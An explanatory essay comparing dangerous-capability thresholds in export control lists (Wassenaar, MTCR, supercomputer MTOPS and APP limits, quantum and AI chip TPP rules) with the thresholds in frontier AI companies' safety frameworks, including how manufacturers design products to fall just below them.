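# Dangerous Capability Thresholds in Export Control Lists and Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

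## What a capability threshold is and who sets one

A capability threshold is a stated level of performance or ability at which a technology counts as dangerous enough to need a licence or a safeguard. Governments have used such thresholds in export control for decades. They publish control lists of the goods, software and technology that need a government licence to export. These lists cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as machine tools, lasers, computer chips and some chemicals. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also adopted thresholds. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require.

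Export control lists mostly define thresholds by properties that an engineer can measure or a customs officer can look up, such as a chip's speed or a pathogen's name, while AI safety frameworks mostly describe what a model would let someone do. This choice affects how closely a threshold matches the danger, how easily a seller or developer can evade it, and who decides whether something has reached it.

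### How states agree a control list

The main list for conventional arms and dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, India, Japan and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. Separate groups keep lists for chemical and biological weapons (the Australia Group), missiles (the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR) and nuclear goods (the Nuclear Suppliers Group). All of them decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. The lists are politically but not legally binding, and as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains, each state applies them through its own laws.

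A change to the Wassenaar list takes a year or more to reach exporters. States propose and discuss amendments during the year, the annual plenary adopts them, usually in December, and governments then write them into national law. Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation, notes that European texts must also be translated into 24 languages. Changes therefore take effect on different dates in different states, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The EU implements the list through Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The United States uses its Commerce Control List, and Britain uses the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025).

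A typical entry names an item, gives a parameter and a number, and adds notes. Entry 1.A.8 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers, among other things, shaped charges, which are explosives formed to focus the blast. The "1" stands for special materials and the "A" for equipment and components. Under this entry, a shaped charge needs a licence only if it holds more than 90 grams of explosive and has a casing at least 75 millimetres across. A note limits this control to charges containing explosives from a separate list.

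The notes to an entry often matter as much as its numbers in determining what is controlled. Notes on composite materials exempt semi-finished parts for sporting goods, and notes on body armour exempt a vest that its wearer travels with. Some entries have no number and list chemicals by name, but the control covers any substance with the same structural formula, whatever it is called. General notes exempt technology in the public domain and most software on ordinary retail sale. Other notes guard against evasion. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) bars exporters from avoiding the controls by shipping a listed component inside an unlisted machine, if the component is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

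### What a listing leads to

An exporter whose product crosses the threshold needs a licence, and officials make much of the judgement about danger only at that stage. Under guidelines collected by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), governments may cover low-risk trade with general licences for whole groups of countries. Otherwise they decide case by case, for specified goods going to a named user. For the most sensitive items, officials are supposed to ask whether the quantity and technical level fit the stated purpose, and they may inspect the goods after delivery or demand a promise not to re-export them. A product below the threshold can also need a licence. Since 2003 the participating states have undertaken to require one for unlisted dual-use goods when the authorities tell the exporter that the goods may serve a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo.

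The same collection contains the criteria for choosing what goes on the list. An item has to be a major or key element for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. States should then weigh four further points:

- foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get a comparable item outside the participating states;
- whether governments can effectively control its export;
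- whether they can write a "clear and objective specification" of it;
- whether another regime already controls it.

The four criteria concern whether a control would work and whether it is needed, not how much harm the item could do. A technology that matters a great deal to an army is still a poor candidate if nobody can describe it in measurable terms or stop it at a border. This is sensible for a licensing office, which has to give every exporter the same answer. But it also means that a list covers only items that are both dangerous and controllable, so an item's absence is weak evidence that it is safe.

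### When consensus fails

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block additions to the group's control lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that a growing number of states have adopted controls on items the group discussed but could not agree on. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden were among the states that added emerging technologies to their national lists, though these controls differ in wording and coverage.

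*EU updates dual-use control list* (Hogan Lovells, 2025) explains that the EU list previously contained only what the international regimes had agreed. An update in force since 15 November 2025 added a "500 series" of entries that lacked such agreement, including quantum computers at 4A506. EU law ties the list to internationally agreed controls, so the member states each accepted the extra controls as commitments they made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and told the Commission so on 23 May 2025. An explanatory memorandum from the European Commission (2025) attributes the small number of ordinary changes that year to Russia's behaviour.

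The workaround has since become routine. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) treats alignment with these extra commitments, like alignment with the regimes, as a normal reason for amending the list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported another such update in September, with additions in chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. It took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs-software company AEB. Member states also keep national lists, and the Commission publishes a compilation of them. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) notes that one member state may require licences for items on another's list.

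The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions for less contested goods. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and the next plenary is due in Vienna this month. But for the technologies that states argue about most, whether a product exceeds the control threshold now depends partly on where its exporter is based.

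### How AI companies set their thresholds

The evaluation organisation METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Several have changed since, including Anthropic's. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research.

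These thresholds have parts comparable to those of a Wassenaar entry, but looser. In the version METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. The item is the model, and the parameter is how much it helps a certain kind of person with a certain task. A technical note defines the baseline, the situation without the model, as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold relies on the word "meaningful" rather than a number like the 90 grams in the shaped-charge entry. Microsoft defends such wording by arguing that the science of measuring these risks is young and a qualitative threshold leaves room to adapt. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical test results.

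Reaching a threshold usually triggers safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at "High" needs strong protections before release, while one at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development. The two main kinds of safeguard are security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and limits on what users can get it to do. Nine of the policies set conditions for stopping a release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

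The larger difference from export control is who decides. An exporter may classify its own product, but a government writes the list entry and grants the licence. An AI company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and chooses the safeguard. Each OpenAI threshold is based on an account of how harm could occur, which an internal Safety Advisory Group approves. All twelve policies provide for some oversight and allow for revision. A company can therefore change its thresholds quickly, whereas Wassenaar needs the agreement of 42 governments. This speed is useful when the technology changes every few months, but a company may also be tempted to loosen a threshold that a valuable product is about to cross.

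Companies have some latitude in testing because a model's results, unlike the weight of a shaped charge, depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. Only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment on elicitation.

### What the law adds

State laws have begun to make these voluntary policies mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company decides where to set them. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its obligations begin in January 2027.

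The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to assess and reduce that risk. Companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code is more specific about thresholds than either American law. According to METR's comparison, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. All three laws select the developers or models they cover partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

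### The danger and its proxy

Every threshold uses something that can be checked as a proxy for a danger. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) aims to restrict missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, along with other systems meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The danger is a nuclear strike on a neighbouring country, and the payload and range figures stand for the weight of a warhead and the distance to a target.

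Range and payload trade off against each other, because a rocket with a lighter load ends its burn at a higher speed. If $s$ is the mass of the empty rocket, $p$ that of its propellant, $w$ that of its warhead and $u$ the speed of its exhaust, then in the simplest model the final speed is

$$v = u \ln\frac{s+p+w}{s+w}$$

and the range is roughly $v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take an invented missile with an empty mass of 1,000 kg, 1,700 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With a 600 kg warhead it flies about 283 km. With 500 kg it flies about 310 km. Its maker could truthfully advertise a range of 280 km for a missile that crosses the line.

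Sellers have good reason to keep a missile's range below 300 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the regime strictly controls missiles above that line (Category I) and gives governments more discretion over the less sensitive Category II. An Arms Control Association table lists the range of Russia's Iskander missile as 400 km in Belarus (the Iskander-M) and 280 km in Armenia (the Iskander-E). Those figures alone do not prove why the Armenian version has a shorter range, but they are what one would expect from sub-threshold design, which means building or configuring a product to fall just below a threshold while keeping most of its usefulness.

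MTCR's *Item 19 Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, part of a handbook for officials, tells them to judge a missile by its inherent capability, including the ability to trade payload for range. That capability may differ a good deal from the manufacturer's specification. A country can also use this trade-off to move a missile over a threshold deliberately. The Insider reports that Russia tested its RS-26 missile with a very small payload to a range of about 5,800 km. The test made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile under one treaty's counting rules, so another treaty's ban on shorter-range missiles did not apply to it.

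A proxy can produce a false alarm, when something harmless crosses the line, or a miss, when something dangerous stays below it. The 500 kg figure produced a miss because chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight, so the regime added Item 19 to cover missiles that reach 300 km only with lighter loads. Wassenaar corrected false alarms in December 2025, when it removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that its members no longer considered militarily significant. Moving a line mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing both at once requires a proxy that tracks the danger more closely, and such proxies tend to be harder to measure.

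Export controls and AI frameworks between them use seven main bases for a threshold:

| Basis | What someone measures or checks | The danger meant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance | How fast a computer or chip calculates | Weapons design, military AI |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP | A model with dangerous general abilities |
| Names on a list | Whether a pathogen, toxin or chemical appears there | Its use as a weapon |
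| Uplift | How much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it | Attacks by people who would otherwise fail |
| Test scores | A model's result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks | Knowledge or skill that helps an attacker |
| Described function | Whether a product or model can do a stated thing | Intrusion into computer systems |
| Rate of progress | How much AI speeds up AI research | Development that outruns human oversight |

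## High-performance computers: thresholds by calculating speed

Until the mid-1980s, the United States had little need for a speed threshold for computer exports because it required a licence for nearly every computer that went to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department removed export controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then needed a way to distinguish these machines from supercomputers, which they still wanted to keep from adversaries because of their use in nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and anti-submarine warfare.

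*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), reports that the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to jointly control the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. They added a new model to the list when it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) per second. The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991, a published speed threshold replaced the list.

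### Counting theoretical operations

The new limit was 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), came from CoCom, the Western export control group that preceded Wassenaar. Exporters calculated a computer's CTP from its hardware, without running a program. The calculation used the speed of each computing element, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. CTP could therefore put a desktop and a supercomputer on one scale, but it only roughly indicated how well either would handle a particular problem.

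By 1993 some ordinary workstations exceeded the limit, and their makers faced the security conditions meant for supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, an employee challenged him to lift the limit. His administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS but settled with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

### The two-bound method

The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored the Stanford study in 1995 to put the next number on a firmer footing. Goodman and colleagues argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only if three premises hold:

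- some problems of great importance to national security need such computers;
- countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems;
- the computers have features that let governments control them.

The first and third premises yield an upper and a lower bound for the threshold.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can get anyway, either because they build it themselves or because governments cannot in practice stop its spread. A small machine that many firms sell in large numbers through many dealers is uncontrollable in this sense. A supercomputer that one firm builds to order is not. For the upper bound, the researchers asked people who ran military applications, such as the design of the F-22 fighter, for the smallest computer on which they could do the job in a useful time. They then looked up that computer's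 CTP. In symbols, let $C$ be the fastest uncontrollable computer, $F$ the fastest one that countries of concern already have, and $r_i$ the least speed that military application $i$ needs. Then

$$L = \max(C, F), \qquad U = \min\{\, r_i : r_i > L \,\}$$

and a defensible threshold $T$ satisfies $L < T \le U$. Below $L$, the control burdens exporters without denying anyone anything. Above $U$, it lets through a computer that a weapons programme needs and could not otherwise get.

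The study put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of weapons research applications began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have satisfied the premises. A cautious government could choose the low end, while one that also cared about sales could go up to just below 7,000 and still protect the same applications.

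Both bounds change over time, however. The lower bound, $L$, rises with the computer market, while the speed needed for a given military calculation tends to fall as programmers find better algorithms. The study projected that $L$ would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. By the study's own figures, $L$ would pass the weapons research group within about two years and the operations group within five.

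The formula does not show this loss. Once $L$ exceeds the speed an application needs, that application drops out of the calculation and $U$ rises to the speed needed by the next one. The method keeps producing a valid range as long as any application remains above $L$, but the range protects fewer applications each time. It gives no answer when none remains above $L$, or when the uncontrollable machines have caught up with the fastest on sale. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

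The government used the study to relax its controls in January 1996. Civilian buyers in about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel, could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while possible military buyers faced a limit of 2,000. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had neither shown the computers to be uncontrollable nor assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

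Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few applications now clearly met all three premises. The second premise proved the hardest to test. The researchers had asked US security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and for what, but received few answers.

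### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could exceed it by connecting many small computers with a fast network and having them share one calculation, a technique called clustering. In August 2000 the president raised the limit for countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from parts that anyone could buy.

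Officials had left clusters out of the calculation. They looked at the processors due to reach the mass market within six months, expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and set the limit slightly above it. A 1998 law also required the president to address all the military uses that a higher limit would make possible. GAO counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered 22.

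Clusters weaken a per-machine limit, but a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS is less useful than a supercomputer with the same rating. Processors in a cluster spend more time waiting for data from one another, which slows the work a great deal when each piece of a problem depends on its neighbours, but only a little when the pieces are independent. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators have to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

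The agencies disagreed about how much this difference mattered when the limit rose again, to 190,000 MTOPS, in January 2002. The State Department argued that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster does not match a single high-performance machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) leaned towards the Defense view and called the increase premature, because it would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves.

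This seems to conflict with GAO's earlier conclusion that controlling individual machines was ineffective. The two are consistent if the control no longer denied computing power but still made it slower and more expensive to get, a benefit that Goodman and colleagues had also recognised. It is unknown how much delay the control caused. Congress had ordered studies of how computer exports affected national security, but the Defense Department had not completed them.

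The case for the 190,000 limit rested on a forecast by industry representatives that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. The president's report named ten companies as suppliers, but GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. Computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The officials responsible told GAO that they had based the number on the market and their view of what they could still control, not on military uses.

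At least one part of the government considered much slower computers dangerous. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The export limit was nineteen times higher. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the limit was based on theoretical performance and effective performance is what a machine achieves on real work, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The limit had risen almost a thousandfold since 1993, doubling about every ten months.

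Even above the threshold, the control was fairly permissive. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Licences usually restricted the computer's location and use, but the Chinese government decided when American inspectors could visit. More than 700 checks were outstanding.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

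By this time the unit, CTP, was as much of a problem as the threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could now do very fast for sound and video. This could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. CTP also undervalued vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which the government considered more important for national security.

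In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The formula is

$$\mathrm{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the peak rate at which processor $i$ performs floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers, in teraflops (trillions per second). The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops, or WT. AI chips do much of their work on shorter numbers, which APP ignores, and the United States controls them by a separate measure of processing performance.

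Take an invented computer with 1,000 processors, each capable of 2 gigaflops, or 0.002 teraflops. If they are ordinary processors, its APP is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.002 = 0.6\ \text{WT}$$

and if they are vector processors it is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.002 = 1.8\ \text{WT}.$$

The first limit under the new measure was 0.75 WT. The vector machine would have needed a licence and the ordinary one would not, although both have a peak speed of 2 teraflops.

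The bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how ordinary machines performed against vector machines over a range of applications. A formula that included memory or the speed of the connections between processors might have separated supercomputers from clusters more directly, but the bureau rejected such formulas because they were hard to define and required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. This choice reflected Wassenaar's demand for a clear and objective specification, and it made the measure somewhat less accurate. It also left the old loophole open, because a customer could still buy two of the ordinary computers above and link them to get 1.2 WT.

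### The limit since 2006

The limit has risen repeatedly since then, each time after a decision by the Wassenaar states:

| In force in the US | Limit | Agreed at Wassenaar | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | December 2005 | US military and energy benchmarks, what governments could still control, and Chinese clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers |
| June 2011 and July 2012 | 3.0 WT, in two steps | December 2009 and December 2011 | Wassenaar decisions, with a justification sent to Congress |
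| August 2014 | 8.0 WT | December 2013 | Rapid progress in processors with several cores |
| From September 2016 | 29 WT, in stages | From December 2015 | Wassenaar decisions, with a justification sent to Congress |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | December 2021 | New processors about to push commercial servers over the line, demand for database servers, and room for a few years' growth |

The 2006 figure was based partly on military need, since the government looked at which computers its defence and energy departments used. The reasons given for later increases do not mention military need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) cites only advances in processor technology. For the 2023 increase, the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) cites demand for bigger servers from banks, hospitals, genetic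 researchers and fraud investigators. The bureau did not argue in either case that a military use of computers had become less dangerous. The summaries of the other increases give no reason beyond the Wassenaar decisions and a report to Congress (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, 2011; Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012; Federal Register, 2016).

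The bureau also expected that raising the limit from 29 to 70 WT would not change the number of licence applications, because the new limit was "keeping pace with advancements" in the technology. The threshold was therefore tracking the market, and between 2006 and 2023 it doubled about every two and a half years. But a weapons simulation that needed a 1 WT computer in 2006 needs no more than that today, and this control has not covered such computers since 2012 at the latest.

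Before the 2023 increase, servers with 32 processors were approaching 29 WT, or about 0.9 WT per processor. A single processor had therefore passed the limit that defined a controlled supercomputer in 2006. It is hard to see how officials could have kept that limit, which would have required licences for ordinary office equipment, much of it available from other countries.

Governments can instead control exports by buyer. The United States keeps a list of foreign organisations it suspects of diverting goods to weapons programmes, and exporters need a licence to sell them even computers below the limit. When GAO wrote in 2000, the list included an Indian computing centre that advertised its own cluster design.

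### Quantum computers

Governments set a threshold for quantum computers before the dangerous use was possible. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, units that can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A large and reliable one could break much of the encryption that protects communications. Since 2023, several countries have adopted almost identical export controls on them, including most of the European states that turned to national lists when Wassenaar members could not agree. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* also names the United Kingdom and Canada, and Nguyen (2025), in a law journal article, adds Norway and the United States.

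According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US Commerce Department proposed an entry for quantum computers in 2021, but coordination between agencies and worries about competitiveness reportedly delayed it. The department did not issue the controls until September 2024. They covered exports to all countries except, as Fortune (2024) reported, those with similar measures of their own.

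The entries combine a number of qubits, starting at 34, with a maximum error rate. A limit on qubits alone would also cover large machines that are too unreliable to be useful, because errors accumulate. If each operation fails with probability $e$, the chance that $n$ operations all succeed is $(1-e)^n$. At one error per thousand operations, a calculation of 1,000 steps runs without error about 37% of the time, and a calculation of 10,000 steps does so less than once in 20,000 attempts.

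Even so, the bottom of the range is low. To simulate 34 perfect qubits, an ordinary computer has to store $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped server. With uncontrolled equipment, a buyer could therefore already do nearly everything that a quantum computer just over the limit can do, though perhaps more slowly. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research network DFN, objected that the limits cover systems too weak for practical applications and that no government had given a valid justification for them. *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers*, a post by MattSparkes on the technology site Slashdot, noted that even the most advanced machines known in 2024 were too small and error-prone to break encryption. When journalists asked for the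 scientific reasoning, the British government cited national security and declined to elaborate.

DFN suspected that governments feared what buyers might develop from today's hardware. Nguyen puts more weight on the stories that policymakers tell and believe about quantum technology's future power than on what engineers can build. Neither explanation makes an early limit unreasonable. Under the two-bound method, the best time to control a technology is while few firms make it and $L$ is still low. Once a mass market exists, little remains to control, as the history of MTOPS shows. But a premature limit burdens researchers and small companies, who need licences to share machines that pose no threat yet.

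The secrecy about the 34-qubit limit is harder to defend. Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that outsiders could repeat, and American law required the president to justify each new computer limit in writing. GAO could therefore check the forecast about 32-processor servers, and found that it was wrong. The governments that first adopted the 34-qubit limit published no comparable reasoning, so a company or laboratory that thinks the limit is too low has no forecast or calculation to dispute.

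## AI chips: thresholds by processing performance and density

In October 2022, the United States added a separate entry for AI chips, 3A090, to its Commerce Control List because the limits on whole computers do not count the 16-bit and 8-bit calculations that AI models mostly use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described the danger as China using AI to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, guide missiles and carry out cyberattacks. The entry controls chips as a proxy for that danger, because chips train the models that help weapons designers and commanders.

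The government has changed its controls on AI chips several times since then. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed new chips for China to stay below the thresholds in two successive versions of the entry.

### The 2022 threshold and the chips built to avoid it

Under the first version, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second.

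The second condition existed because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the control by failing either one, and would naturally choose the one that mattered less to its customers. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the new H100 with connections cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The H100 was about three times as fast as the A100. Both modified chips kept their full calculating speed for AI work, and Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence.

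### Total processing performance and performance density

A year after the first rule, the bureau concluded that chips below the threshold could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Its October 2023 rule removed the connection speed from the cut-offs and based them on two other measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = 2 \times \mathrm{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

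MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of an AI model's computation. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

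This definition resolved an ambiguity in the 2022 rule. Exporters had told the bureau that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no standard meaning for it, so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. Multiplying by bit length also makes chips easier to compare. For example, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is 4,992 either way. TPP excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

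The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern (non-planar) transistors. The bureau added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,956, which is below the 4,800 threshold. But each would keep the H100's performance density of about 19, so the 2023 rule would cover all four.

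The rule has two tiers, and a chip falls into one if it meets either pair of conditions:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers the most powerful data-centre chips. The lower tier covers weaker chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train a large model. The 2023 rule let exporters ship lower-tier chips to China under an exception if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

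Published specifications are enough to place a chip. For the A100, the calculation is $2 \times 156 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, and $4{,}992 / 826 \approx 6.0$. The same steps for Nvidia's other chips give:

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Connections (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
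| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The A800 and H800 now fell well inside the upper tier, because slower connections do not reduce TPP. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the 2023 package by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the package as closing loopholes and relayed press reports that updates would follow at least once a year.

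Gaming chips posed a different problem because the fastest of them are also good at AI. The bureau exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 the company released the RTX 4090 D for China, with some processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,707. The exemption depends partly on how the seller describes the product, which is a weaker test than a measurable specification.

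### Three chips just below the lines

By November 2023 Nvidia had planned three data-centre chips for China, each just below a different cut-off. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the floor of 1,600. The L20 exceeds that floor at 1,912, but its performance density is about 3.1, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400.

The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2, and it did because its die is large. It uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of the computing capacity disabled, which lowers the TPP but not the area, so the density falls. If Nvidia had put the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have needed a licence or the notification exception. The density limit therefore worked as the bureau intended against small, efficient chips, but a manufacturer could stay under it by wasting silicon.

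By TPP, one H100 equals

$$\frac{15{,}824}{2{,}368} \approx 6.7$$

Comparing the H20 with a faster chip by calculating speed is fair for training, where that speed is usually the limiting factor, although a buyer who needs 6.7 H20s instead of one faster chip also pays for more electricity, space and cabling. The same comparison can be badly wrong for running a finished model.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion one-byte weights, reading these 70 gigabytes takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 17.5. The calculation for each token, about 140 billion operations, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. If the chips do no other work, the H20 generates about 57 tokens per second for a single user and the H100 about 48,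 even though the H20 has lower processing performance.

The H100 performs better relative to the H20 as more people use the model at once, because a chip can read the weights once for all users but must do more calculation for each additional user. In this example, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. Beyond that, its calculating speed limits it, while the H100 can serve nearly 300 users before reaching its own calculating limit. Real systems also need memory for other purposes, such as storing each conversation, which favours the H20 because it has 96 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80.

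TPP does not measure memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory), which is higher on the H20 than on the H100, or connections between chips, on which the two are equal. It also leaves out software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another company's chip with the same TPP can take them months. TPP therefore overstated the difference between an H20 and an H100 for many customers, and understated the difference between an H20 and a Chinese chip with the same TPP.

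The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A million H20s have the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s, but the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. Memory bandwidth mattered less when the bureau wrote the 2023 rule, because most concern was about training. Models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which became common from late 2024, use far more of their computing to generate tokens.

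### The licence decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without changing 3A090, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government had in effect added the measures missing from 3A090, but it did so privately, to one company, and used the H20 as the reference point. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

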